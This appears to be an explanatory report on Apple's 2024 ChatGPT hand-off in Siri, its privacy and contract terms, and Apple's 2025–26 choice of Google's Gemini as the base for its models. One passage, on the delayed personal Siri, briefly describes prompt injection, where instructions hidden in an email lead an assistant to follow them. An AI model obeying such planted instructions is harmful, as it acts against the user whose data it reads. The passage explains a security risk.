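# Apple's Gemini deal and what it meant for OpenAI's ChatGPT integration in Siri

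## Siri, Apple Intelligence and the ways a chatbot reaches a phone

In June 2024 Apple announced that Siri, the iPhone's assistant, would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. ChatGPT stayed in Siri, so it is not obvious what OpenAI lost, though much of the press called the deal a setback for the company.

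Besides Apple, this report covers four frontier model vendors, companies that sell access to the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the models behind it. Google makes Gemini and also runs the search engine and the Android phone system. Anthropic makes Claude. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and appears in 2026 court papers as SpaceXAI.

### Apple's assistant and the models behind it

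Siri is Apple's voice and text assistant. Apple introduced it on the iPhone in 2011, and for most of the time since, people have used it for short commands such as setting a timer or sending a text. In June 2026 Apple showed a rebuilt version called Siri AI, which can hold a conversation, search the user's messages and mail, and carry out actions inside apps (Apple, 2026). Apple released it on 14 September 2026, still labelled a beta.

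Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the generative AI features in its operating systems, which it introduced in 2024. They include tools that rewrite text, summarise notifications and edit photos, and Siri uses Apple Intelligence too. The Apple Foundation Models (AFM), the AI models that Apple runs under its own name, power the features users see in both. TidBITS's *Apple Turns to Google's Gemini to Power Siri and Apple Intelligence* describes a foundation model as a core system on which a company builds its other features. Some of Apple's models are small enough to run on the phone, and the rest run on servers.

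Before Google became involved, Apple's ambitions for these models were fairly modest. The 2025 generation centred on a large model for servers and a compact on-device model with about three billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Apple (2025) recommended the smaller model to app developers for jobs like summarising and short dialogue, but warned them that it was "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". In Apple's own tests, human graders ranked the server model behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. These limits help explain why Apple wanted Siri to have access to another company's chatbot.

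The servers have a name of their own, Private Cloud Compute. Apple built this system for requests too heavy for the device, and its selling point is that the operator can neither keep nor read what users send. The five requirements in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* are terse, but they translate roughly as follows:

- **Stateless computation:** the server uses a request to produce the answer and then retains nothing.
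- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself has to enforce the privacy rules, so that nobody need rely on a company policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no back door into a running server.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one person's requests.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can inspect the software and check that the servers run it.

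Until 2026 all of this ran on Apple's own hardware. Apple has since extended it to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres for the most demanding requests, and Apple devices will trust only software there that Apple has cryptographically approved. Google owns some of the machines that process Siri requests, but Apple says Google cannot see the requests. In June 2026, however, Apple said the Google-hosted part would reach its full protections gradually, over a summer preview period.

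Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a large model extracts the day, hour and diet from ten thousand messages like "Friday at seven, and Ana doesn't eat meat". A developer then trains a small model on those ten thousand pairs of messages and answers until it gives much the same answers as the large one on new messages. The small model can then do this job on a phone without connecting to the large one, though it may do badly on anything the examples left out. Apple had already used distillation in 2025 with a stronger model of its own. For the 2026 generation, it used Google's. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told reporters that Apple had refined four of its five new models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models" (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026).

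### Four routes to a phone user

An AI company can reach phone users with its model in at least four ways. The user can install the company's app. The phone's assistant can pass a request to the company's chatbot. The assistant can use the company's model to do its own work. The phone maker can make the company's service the default for some task. The last three are forms of device distribution, which means reaching people through what a phone maker builds in or presets.

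| Route | Whose brand the user sees | Who holds the account and the data | Who can replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed app | The AI company's | The AI company | The user |
| Hand-off | The assistant's, then the chatbot's | The AI company if the user signs in; otherwise there is no account and the company may not keep the request | The phone maker; the user can refuse or switch it off |
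| Underlying model | The assistant's | The phone maker | The phone maker |
| Preset default | The supplier's | The supplier | The phone maker, or the user in settings |

The installed app gives an AI company the most control. Someone who opens the ChatGPT app is OpenAI's customer, on OpenAI's terms, and Apple mostly just distributes the app. Tom's Guide's *Beyond ChatGPT* points out that Apple takes a cut of subscriptions people set up through its App Store. The drawback is that people have to download the app and remember to open it. The app also predates the other routes described here. When Apple began testing ChatGPT inside Siri, BGR's *Apple Intelligence Offers Improved ChatGPT Privacy, But There's A Catch* cautioned readers not to confuse the new feature with the app they could already download.

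In a hand-off, the assistant passes a request to another company's named chatbot and shows the answer. ChatGPT in Siri is the standard example. According to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026), Siri offers to send ChatGPT a question that Siri cannot handle, or the user asks for ChatGPT by name.

OpenAI benefits much more from these requests when the user signs in to a ChatGPT account, which is optional. Under the terms in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, if the user isn't signed in, OpenAI may use the request only to answer it, may not train models on it, and may not store it unless the law requires it. If the user is signed in, OpenAI's ordinary policies apply. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* adds that the conversation then goes into the user's chat history, and that OpenAI may use it to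 improve its services if the user's settings allow. When a user isn't signed in, OpenAI therefore provides the computing and gets some brand exposure, but no customer record or training data.

Google took the route of supplying an underlying model, which powers the assistant itself, usually without its maker's name on the screen. Apple and Google said in a joint statement published on 12 January that Apple's next foundation models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power Siri (Google, 2026).

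The deal quickly caused confusion, partly because of the word "Gemini". Lovejoy (2026) complained in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* that Google uses the name for both a family of models and the assistant on Android phones. Apple took technology from the models, not from the assistant. At a press session in June 2026, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, went further, saying that Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, no code from the Gemini app, and no Google Search as the base of its knowledge. 9to5Mac published his remarks at length in *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Siri AI also keeps its conversation history in Apple's own app and syncs it through iCloud.

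A company that supplies the underlying model has little hold on users, because the phone maker can change suppliers without changing the product's name or look. Apple has done this before with maps. According to TidBITS, the maps on the first iPhone in 2007 ran on Google's data and technology, and Apple switched to its own in 2012. Apple kept its map users despite a bad launch.

The fourth route, the preset default, has involved the most money so far. Google Search is the default in Safari, Apple's browser, and TidBITS puts Google's payment to Apple for that position at $20 billion. Apple would reportedly pay roughly $1 billion for Gemini. A supplier pays the phone maker to be the default because the supplier gets the visit, the data and the chance to show advertising. The phone maker keeps all of these when it only uses the supplier's underlying model, so it pays the supplier instead. Users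 can change the search default in the iPhone's settings, but the size of Google's payment suggests the company expects most people not to.

One company can reach the iPhone by several routes. Google has apps on the phone, is the default search engine and supplies the model underlying Siri. Siri may also hand off requests to Gemini. In March 2026, MacRumors, citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple planned a system called Extensions that would let users choose other chatbots for Siri to call, including Gemini and Claude. Tom's Guide noted that such requests would go to the Gemini service itself, separately from the arrangement for Siri's own models. An iPhone owner could then use Google's technology in Siri without seeing Google's name, or ask for Gemini by name and get a different product with different privacy terms.

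The table may also need revising eventually. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) described code in the September test versions of Apple's systems that would let users swap Siri AI for a rival. If Apple enables it, users would gain some of Apple's control over what powers the assistant. However, code in a test version is only weak evidence that a feature is coming.

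### One request by two routes

A single request can illustrate the difference between a hand-off and an underlying model. Suppose a friend has texted that she is free on Friday at seven and is bringing Ana, who is vegetarian. The phone's owner tells Siri, "Plan a dinner from my friend's message."

Before Siri AI, Siri could pass requests to ChatGPT if the user had turned the feature on (it was off by default). Software first checked whether the user had explicitly asked for ChatGPT. If not, it assessed whether ChatGPT might be useful, and if so, Siri asked for permission. Once the user agreed, Siri sent OpenAI the request, any attachments and a few details such as the time zone, country and device type. It hid the phone's IP address and supplied only an approximate location.

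The friend's message is not on that list. OpenAI receives what the user chooses to send, so unless the user pastes in the text or attaches a picture of it, ChatGPT gets a request to plan a dinner from a message it doesn't have. With the text, it can write a good vegetarian menu and a shopping list, which Siri displays. The user then has to add the dinner to the calendar. If the user has connected a ChatGPT account, the menu also appears in the ChatGPT app, where the user can continue the conversation without going through Apple.

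With Siri AI, the same words go to Apple software called the System Orchestrator, which Federighi described step by step. It can search an index of the user's personal content, which is how it would find the friend's text, or read the screen if the text is already open. It then sends the request to a model on the phone if that model can handle it, or to a larger one in Private Cloud Compute if not. It uses an Apple-run knowledge service for facts from outside the phone, and tools that apps make available for actions. Apple's demonstrations come close to this example: Siri AI finds a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or takes a text about a potluck, helps the user decide what to bring and puts a recipe in Notes. MacRumors includes adding a meeting to the calendar in its list of sample requests. The user never sees Google's name or needs a Google account, and nothing is saved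 in a Google chat history.

Siri's underlying model works from inside the phone, where it can use the user's messages, calendar and apps. A chatbot that receives a request from Siri has only what Siri passes to it, although ChatGPT may well write the better menu. Apple reserved the underlying role for its own models both before and after Google helped build them. OpenAI's models never had that role, so Google's arrival did not displace them from it.

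However, the two products compete for the same requests. The old Siri referred questions to ChatGPT when it had no good answer, while Apple says Siri AI can answer on "virtually any topic". According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, nothing goes to ChatGPT on a phone with Siri AI until the user asks for ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore keep its place in Siri and still receive fewer questions through it.

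## ChatGPT in Siri: the 2024 agreement and how the feature worked

OpenAI got its place in Siri because Apple needed a chatbot before it had a good one of its own. By the spring of 2024, ChatGPT had been public for well over a year, and Google was building its Gemini chatbot into Android. Apple was developing a large language model, reportedly called Ajax internally. *Apple needs to bring Siri in from the cold* (Meyer, 2024) reported two days before Apple's June developer conference that the model wasn't ready for release. Apple had held talks with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

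Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Meyer that a deal with OpenAI would be a "stopgap measure" while Apple's developers built their own model. Cornwall also expected Apple to play down its supplier and present the results as its own, but Apple displayed ChatGPT's name every time Siri offered to use it.

### Why ChatGPT and not Gemini

John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI and a former senior Google executive, preferred Gemini to ChatGPT and cited privacy concerns about OpenAI, according to Gurman and Bennett (2025) in *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*. He lost the argument to Apple's corporate development team, which negotiates its deals. Tech Edition's *Ex-Siri boss urged Apple to choose Gemini over ChatGPT, reports say* adds that he doubted ChatGPT's long-term potential.

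This account is plausible, but it came out almost a year after the decision, in an article about how Apple's AI work had gone wrong. By then Giannandrea no longer ran Siri, and people sympathetic to him had some reason to remember him as right. He knew Google's technology well from his years there, but he may also have been partial to it.

In public, Apple gave a simpler reason. In an interview on the day of the announcement, Craig Federighi, its software chief, who was on stage with Giannandrea, said the company wanted to "start with the best". *Craig Federighi says Apple hopes to add Google Gemini* (Miller, 2024) reports that he also said people would probably come to prefer different models for different jobs, perhaps one for creative writing and another for coding. Apple wanted to let them bring "a model of their choice", and he named Gemini as a likely addition, though he had nothing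 to announce.

Apple was already talking about OpenAI's main rival within hours of unveiling the partnership. But Federighi was describing a second chatbot that users could choose for Siri's hand-offs, not the arrangement Apple and Google announced in January 2026, in which Google would help build the models behind Siri itself.

Apple's internal studies reportedly found ChatGPT 25% more accurate than the new Siri and able to answer 30% more questions, according to MacRumors' *Apple Believes Its AI Technology Is Two Years Behind Rivals* (2024). These figures became public in October, four months after the announcement, and nobody has reported when Apple ran the studies, so the gap may not have been what led Apple to add ChatGPT. The figures also compare ChatGPT only with Siri, so they can't explain why Apple passed over Gemini.

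### What the companies announced

On 10 June 2024, Apple (2024) and OpenAI (2024) announced in nearly the same words that ChatGPT would come to Siri and Apple's Writing Tools later that year, on iPhones, iPads and Macs. It would run on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. People could use it free without an account, and ChatGPT subscribers could connect their accounts to use their paid features. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended Apple's conference. Neither company mentioned money or how long the arrangement would last.

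Apple described the ChatGPT integration near the end of a long press release that was mostly about its own features. These included a Siri that would be able to find a podcast a friend had recommended in a message, or work out when the user's mother's flight would land. Apple intended its own models to handle those requests and ChatGPT to answer questions that Siri needed outside help with.

The conference demonstration showed this division. A user told Siri they had fresh salmon, lemons and tomatoes and asked for help planning a five-course meal. Siri asked whether to use ChatGPT, the user tapped a button, and the menu appeared. In *Thoughts on the WWDC 2024 keynote on Apple Intelligence*, the software developer Willison remarked on how prominent the permission prompts were.

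The feature arrived on 11 December 2024 with iOS 18.2 and the matching updates for iPad and Mac. It reached users before the more personal Siri it was supposed to supplement, which Apple (2024) still listed that day for "the months to come".

### Using the feature, step by step

The only iPhones that supported the feature were the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and the iPhone 16 range. The standard iPhone 15, then just over a year old, did not. iPads needed an A17 Pro or M1 chip or later, and Macs an M1 or later. Users also had to set both the device and Siri to one of seven national varieties of English. Mac owners in the European Union could use the feature from the start, but Apple said iPhone and iPad owners there would have to wait until April 2025.

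After enabling Apple Intelligence, users had to open Settings, tap "Apple Intelligence & Siri", then "ChatGPT", and switch on "Use ChatGPT". MacRumors' *Everything Your iPhone Can Do With ChatGPT* shows the option under a heading called "Extensions", although ChatGPT was the only chatbot on offer. Siri could also suggest ChatGPT to people who hadn't set it up, unless they turned off "Setup Prompts", according to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*.

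Either the user asked for ChatGPT by name or Siri offered it. If a request named ChatGPT, such as "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", Siri sent it to OpenAI without asking anything further. When Siri offered ChatGPT, the user could choose a web search instead, according to iPhone Life's *Use ChatGPT with Siri (iOS 18.2)*.

Users could turn off "Confirm ChatGPT Requests" to let Siri send suitable questions to ChatGPT without asking first. Siri still asked before sending any file.

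Apple did not explain in its privacy notice how the software determined that ChatGPT might be useful. The criteria mattered a good deal to OpenAI because they affected how often users saw the offer to use ChatGPT. When Siri handled a request itself, users could get ChatGPT's answer only by asking for ChatGPT by name. MacRumors found that doing so gave users access to much more of the feature, such as making pictures with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. MacRumors thought the results were generally better than those of Apple's Image Playground.

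In the feature Apple shipped in 2024, Siri could offer to use ChatGPT without the user naming it, as the salmon demonstration and Apple's notice both show. Some later accounts make the feature sound more hidden than that. The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*, for example, wrongly described users as having to say the word "ChatGPT" to reach OpenAI's models. That description may still match many people's experience if Siri seldom made the offer, but no published figures show how often it did.

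### What OpenAI received

9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s handling privacy with iOS 18.2’s ChatGPT integration* reproduced the privacy notice from the test version of iOS 18.2. For people without a ChatGPT account, the notice listed only the request, any attachments and a general location. The time zone, country and device type mentioned earlier come from a version Apple revised in December 2025. Apple may have started sending more data, or it may have described the same practice more fully.

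If the user asked ChatGPT about something on the screen, Siri offered to send a screenshot or, for a long document, the whole file.

Apple hid the user's IP address so that OpenAI could not link one session to the next. OpenAI also had to discard requests from people who weren't signed in, so it would have had trouble telling how many people had sent them. Apple was better placed to measure use because, under the same notice, it collected the number of requests sent to ChatGPT and the approximate size of requests and answers, though without tying them to anyone's Apple account.

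Linking an account removed the limits on what OpenAI could keep and gave the user access to OpenAI's more powerful models. People without an account could use GPT-4o up to a daily limit, then dropped to a "basic mode" until 24 hours had passed. MacRumors guessed that this mode ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini, and noticed little difference in everyday use. The small difference was good for users, but it can't have helped OpenAI sell subscriptions.

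People who weren't signed in to ChatGPT could choose to continue a Siri conversation in ChatGPT's app or website, and from then on OpenAI handled their data under its ordinary privacy policy.

Siri showed ChatGPT's answer in its own scrollable window, with a button for copying the text. Pictures had a save button, and in Messages they went straight into the text field. People without a ChatGPT account had no chat history, so MacRumors suggested telling Siri to "Save this to my notes" while the answer was still open. OpenAI later thought these small windows made ChatGPT look less capable than it was.

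### ChatGPT elsewhere in the system

Apple also put ChatGPT into Writing Tools, the menu for rewriting and proofreading text in most apps. Apple's own models did the rewriting. A new option called Compose let the user describe the text they wanted and have ChatGPT write it from scratch. The user could attach a file or photo for reference, and ChatGPT suggested follow-up requests in the same panel.

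Visual intelligence worked through the camera. At launch it was available only on the iPhone 16 models, which had the button it required. Users could point the phone at something and tap "Ask" to have ChatGPT explain it, or search Google for somewhere to buy it. Google was already supplying part of an Apple Intelligence feature in 2024, as a search engine.

Image Playground, Apple's app for making pictures, ran on Apple's own models in 2024 and gained ChatGPT later. Fortune (2025) reported that the improved image generation and screenshot analysis presented at Apple's June 2025 conference "came courtesy of partners, including OpenAI and Google". OpenAI's presence on Apple devices therefore grew somewhat in the second year, even as the partnership soured.

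### Who paid, and what each side hoped for

Apple paid OpenAI nothing, according to people briefed on the deal who were cited in *Apple isn't paying OpenAI to use ChatGPT* (Gurman, 2024) three days after the announcement. They said Apple believed that putting OpenAI's brand and technology on hundreds of millions of devices was worth at least as much as a fee. Both companies declined to comment.

OpenAI paid to run ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so each question from Siri cost it money. It could recover that money only if some Siri users became paying ChatGPT customers, at $20 a month or more. Apple would take a share of those sales, whether people subscribed in the ChatGPT app or in the iPhone's Settings. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI preparing ‘legal action’ against Apple over Siri partnership* describes Apple's share of subscriptions as the only payment between the two companies.

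Apple's gain was more immediate. It could offer an advanced chatbot without paying for the computing, and perhaps sell some new phones. According to Gurman's sources, Apple also expected chatbots to reduce the billions it earned from Google for being Safari's default search engine, and hoped to replace that income in the longer term by taking a share of what AI companies made on its devices.

According to The Next Web, Apple likened the ChatGPT opportunity to its search deal with Google during the 2024 talks. iClarified's *OpenAI Considers Legal Action Against Apple Over ChatGPT Integration* (2026) gives the same account, but both rely on one Bloomberg report, so they don't confirm each other.

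If Apple did say this, the comparison made the offer sound better than it was, because Google is the default search engine in Safari, whereas users had to turn on ChatGPT in Siri and then usually approve each use.

OpenAI nonetheless reportedly believed that the arrangement "could generate billions of dollars per year in subscriptions". At $20 a month, or $240 a year before Apple's cut, even $2 billion a year would have required more than eight million subscribers. That is about 4% of 200 million device owners, which looks ambitious for a feature that people could use for free.

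The evidence for these hopes is weaker than the evidence on payment. It dates from May 2026, when Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing possible legal action. A company preparing for a legal dispute has an interest in describing its expectations as large and reasonable. Gurman's sources said in 2024 that neither side expected meaningful revenue, "at least at the outset". Both accounts can be true if OpenAI expected little revenue at first and much more later.

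### What is known of the contract

When Apple and OpenAI made the deal, they did not disclose the size of Apple's cut, the length of the agreement, or how either side could end it. Most of what the press reported about the terms traces back to Bloomberg's Mark Gurman and his anonymous sources, and much of the apparent corroboration in other outlets repeats his reporting. His reporting on the absence of payment has held up, and in 2026 an OpenAI executive's account matched his on exclusivity too.

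The least clear part of the agreement is what Apple promised about promotion. OpenAI reportedly expected "prime placement" in Siri and deeper integration across more of Apple's apps, but it is unclear from the reporting whether Apple promised either in writing. The OpenAI executive quoted by Bloomberg recalled that Apple would not say exactly what the product would be, and told OpenAI to "take a leap of faith and trust us". If that is accurate, the contract probably did not describe the feature in much detail. It could still have included a general duty to promote ChatGPT, and OpenAI's later talk of a breach of contract suggests that its lawyers thought the contract contained a term they could rely on.

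The reports agree that the deal was not exclusive. Gurman wrote this in June 2024, adding that Apple was already discussing Gemini with Google, and the OpenAI executive said in 2026 that the partnership "wasn't meant to be exclusive from the start". xAI argued otherwise in court. Gurman caused some confusion in late 2024 by writing that Apple would "probably give OpenAI a nice window of exclusivity", since it wasn't paying for the technology. The remark, which 9to5Mac quoted, was a prediction of what Apple would do, not a report of a contract term.

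Gurman had expected an agreement on Gemini before the end of 2024, but ChatGPT remained the only outside chatbot in Siri for much longer. In the spring of 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that his company was still working on a deal to bring Gemini to iPhones, Courthouse News reported.

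## How Apple came to choose Gemini, March 2025 to January 2026

On 7 March 2025 Apple admitted that the more personal Siri it had promised the previous June would be late. Jacqueline Roy, a spokeswoman, said the work would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple expected to release the features "in the coming year". Her full statement, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), also listed the ChatGPT integration among Apple's recent improvements to Siri. Apple was unable to deliver the features it had advertised even with the best-known chatbot already integrated into Siri.

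John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, used one of Apple's own examples to explain the difficulty. A user asks, "When is Mom's flight landing?" Siri has to find the flight in the user's mail or messages, work out that the question is about a current trip and not one from 2019, and look up the flight's status. It has to get this right every time, because the user may be about to drive to the airport.

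ChatGPT could probably have picked out the right trip if it had the emails. But Siri would have had to find the right email first, which was much of the problem. The alternative was to let OpenAI search people's mail, which would have broken Apple's privacy promises. Sending more questions to ChatGPT would not give Apple the better model it needed inside its own system.

In June 2025 Craig Federighi explained the delay in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*. He said Apple had been working on two versions of Siri's architecture at once. It built the 2024 demonstrations on the earlier version and had "high confidence" of shipping it by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers spent months improving that version but couldn't make it reliable enough, so in the spring of 2025 Apple dropped it and moved to the later one. Federighi spoke of both versions as Apple's own work.

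Willison (2025) suspected instead that security had caused the delay. The new Siri would read private data, operate apps and take in text from strangers, such as emails. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and get the assistant to follow them, a trick called prompt injection. Federighi talked about quality and didn't mention this risk, but a Siri that was vulnerable to it probably wouldn't have met Apple's standards either.

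### The search for a supplier

At the end of June, Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) reported that Apple had been talking to Anthropic and OpenAI about using their models for Siri. Apple had asked both to train versions it could test on its own cloud servers. According to The Decoder's *Apple weighs abandoning its own AI for Siri*, the push came from Federighi and from Mike Rockwell, who now ran Siri. Their team had tried Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and Claude had done best.

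At this stage Apple was considering an outside model for a later product. It still planned to release the delayed personal features in an update to iOS 26. MacRumors' *Apple Could Use ChatGPT or Claude to Power Siri* (2025) treated the rebuilt, more conversational Siri as a separate project, probably for iOS 27 in the autumn of 2026. By August, press reports no longer distinguished between the two projects and described an outside model for a Siri that Apple hoped to release the following spring.

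On 22 August, Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025) reported that Apple had "recently approached" Google about a custom model for the following year's Siri, and that Google had begun training one to run on Apple's servers. Apple's team had tried Gemini by June, but apparently hadn't yet asked Google to build anything.

Two versions of the new Siri were competing inside Apple, in what 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI ‘bake-off’ underway* calls a "bake-off". One, code-named Linwood, ran on Apple's own models, and the other, Glenwood, ran on an outside company's. Apple was still weeks from choosing between them, according to the Reuters summary in Tuoi Tre News' *Apple in talks to use Google's Gemini AI to power revamped Siri* (2025).

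In September Apple and Google signed a formal agreement for Apple to evaluate a Gemini model. Apple was still testing its own models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic at that point, according to Particle.news' *Apple Reaches Deal to Test Google’s Gemini for Revamped Siri*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported on 5 November that the two companies were finalising an agreement under which Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

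Google's model would be eight times as large as Apple's existing server model, which had 150 billion parameters, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. In another article, 9to5Mac explained that Google's model would probably use a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many specialised sub-networks and uses only some of them for any given input. The total number of parameters would then overstate the computing that each request needs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also stopped publishing the sizes of their flagship models, so outsiders could not tell whether Apple's custom model was bigger or smaller than the Gemini already available to the public.

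According to a Bloomberg report quoted by Gruber (2025), the Google model would serve as Siri's planner, which determines how to carry out a complicated request, and its summariser, which pulls information together into an answer. In the flight example, the planner would set the steps of searching the mail, taking the flight number from it and checking the airline's data, and the summariser would turn the results into a sentence. Apple's own models would still handle some of Siri's other functions.

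Nearly everything known about this search comes from Mark Gurman of Bloomberg and his unnamed sources. The January announcement confirmed his main claim, that Apple would build on Gemini, which makes the rest of his reporting more believable. Apple has never confirmed the test results or the prices.

### What counted for and against each candidate

Using its own models would let Apple control them and avoid paying another company. By August 2025 it was testing one with a trillion parameters, and managers hoped to have it ready for customers in 2026. But Apple had been losing AI researchers, including the head of the team that built its models, and had already missed one public deadline for Siri. It therefore regarded Gemini as a stopgap and reportedly planned to replace it with a model of its own.

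Anthropic was the early favourite. In an interview described in MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026), Gurman said Apple had been "going to rebuild Siri around Claude". Claude had come first in Apple's tests in June, and Gurman reported in November that it had also beaten Gemini in the bake-off. According to Gurman, Apple's staff also used Claude heavily in product development, and the company ran custom versions of it on its own servers.

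Price was the obstacle to a deal with Anthropic. The June reports mentioned a fee of several billion dollars a year that would rise over time. Gurman later said the price would have doubled annually for three years, and that Anthropic was holding Apple "over a barrel". If "several billion" had meant only $2 billion in the first year, Apple would have paid $8 billion in the third year and $14 billion over all three, compared with roughly $3 billion to Google.

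Apple could have afforded Anthropic's price. In January 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $143.8 billion, according to the transcript in *This is Tim* (Snell, 2026). But it evidently didn't think Claude was worth so much more than Gemini, and it may not have wanted to depend on a supplier whose price climbed that steeply. Gurman's description is also how a buyer would describe the negotiation, and these reports don't include Anthropic's version.

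Google offered something nearly as good for much less. In the November column that Gruber quotes, Gurman wrote that Google "made more sense financially", partly because the companies already had a search relationship. Gruber pointed out that Apple could view the new fee as a 5% reduction in what Google already paid it for search.

Gruber used all three companies' chatbots and thought they were close in quality, with Siri at least two generations behind. He compared Apple to someone who test-drives a Mercedes and a BMW and slightly prefers the Mercedes, but gets a far better price on the BMW. If he was right about how close the models were, Apple gave up little quality by choosing on price. But he couldn't see Apple's tests, and using a chatbot is a poor guide to how well its model would plan actions across an iPhone's apps.

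He also wondered why Google would sell so cheaply, since $1 billion was negligible to a company taking in over $100 billion a quarter. He guessed that Google wanted to keep OpenAI and Anthropic out. There is no direct evidence for this, but it would explain the price. If Google did accept a low price to keep rivals out, a company that needed to make money on the contract itself would have had trouble matching the offer.

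Unlike Anthropic, Google had the drawback of competing with Apple in phones. Liedtke (2026), in *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google’*, recalled that Google's advertisements for its Pixel phone had mocked the iPhone's AI failings the previous summer. Apple seems to have accepted this, perhaps because the two companies had long been both rivals and partners.

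A US court had found Google's search business to be an illegal monopoly, and the judge could have banned Google's payments to Apple. In September 2025 he allowed them to continue, with some changes. AppleInsider argued that this cleared the way for the Gemini deal, because it would no longer endanger the companies' more lucrative search deal. The ruling can't be why Apple approached Google, since Apple had done so by August, but it may help explain why the companies were ready to sign by the end of the year.

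Privacy comes up as a reason for choosing Google mainly in outside commentary. In *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026), Hamza Mudassir, who runs an AI startup and teaches at Cambridge, suggested that Google could give firmer guarantees about data because it owns its cloud. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on Microsoft's. This difference would matter if the supplier's data centres handled the requests, but Apple had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for models that could run on Apple's servers, and Claude was reportedly already running there for Apple's staff. Under that arrangement, Google had no clear advantage. Its cloud would have mattered more if Apple expected to outgrow its own servers, as it later did.

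Much less is known about OpenAI's candidacy. OpenAI already had a contract with Apple, and in June it looked like the natural alternative if Anthropic wouldn't lower its price. Claude reportedly beat both OpenAI's model and Gemini in Apple's tests, but no report says how those two compared or what OpenAI asked for. John Giannandrea had worried about OpenAI and privacy in 2024, but he had since lost control of Siri. Apple's most likely objection was that OpenAI was becoming a rival, since it was planning a device with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026) speculated that Apple saw that device as a threat but wasn't much bothered by Google's Pixel, which would fit Apple's choice of Gemini.

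### The joint statement of 12 January 2026

Apple and Google confirmed the arrangement publicly, although Bloomberg had expected them to keep quiet about it, with Google as an unadvertised supplier. CNBC obtained a statement on 12 January, and Google then posted a joint version on X and on its own website. Apple held no event. Gruber wrote in Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google* that he found no sign that Apple had sent its wording to anyone but CNBC.

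In the version of their joint statement that Google published, Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in which Apple would base the next generation of its foundation models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. They said these models "will help power future Apple Intelligence features", including a more personalised Siri due that year. Apple had chosen Google's technology, they explained, because it had determined after "careful evaluation" that the technology "provides the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models". They also promised that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute, with the same privacy standards.

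Gruber enjoyed the repetition of "foundation" and wrote that a foundation shouldn't need another foundation under it. He took the wording as an accidental admission that Apple's models hadn't really had a foundation.

The arrangement was broader than the one Bloomberg had described in November, in which Gemini would do two jobs within Siri. Gemini would now be the base for a generation of Apple's models, and so for features beyond Siri as well. But the companies committed only to the "next" generation and did not say what would happen after that, so the wording is compatible with Apple's reported hope of replacing Gemini.

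The companies didn't disclose the price or length of the deal, or say whether it was exclusive. They didn't name a version of Gemini or say how Apple would turn it into its own model. "Cloud technology" could have meant a range of things, from the software Google uses to train models to space in its data centres. Asked about the terms, Apple declined to comment and Google referred CNBC back to the statement. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) added only Bloomberg's earlier figure of $1 billion a year.

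Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, took questions about the deal on a call with analysts on 29 January. MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026) quotes him repeating the line about the "most capable foundation" almost word for word. He said of the arrangement itself, "we're not releasing the details of that."

The joint statement doesn't mention ChatGPT or OpenAI either. When reporters asked, Apple told Reuters that there were no major changes to the ChatGPT integration, according to RTÉ's *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri*. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson also told The Information, a technology news site, that using more of Gemini would not affect Apple's agreement with OpenAI.

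Apple's assurance was accurate, since ChatGPT did remain in Siri, but it covered only the feature and the contract, not how often Siri would send people to ChatGPT.

### Price, length and form of the contract

Within days, the Financial Times reported that the companies would structure the deal as a cloud computing contract, under which Apple could pay Google several billion dollars over time. The newspaper's source was a single unnamed person familiar with the agreement. Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* quotes the passage, along with an estimate by Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, that the contract could be worth $5 billion to Google.

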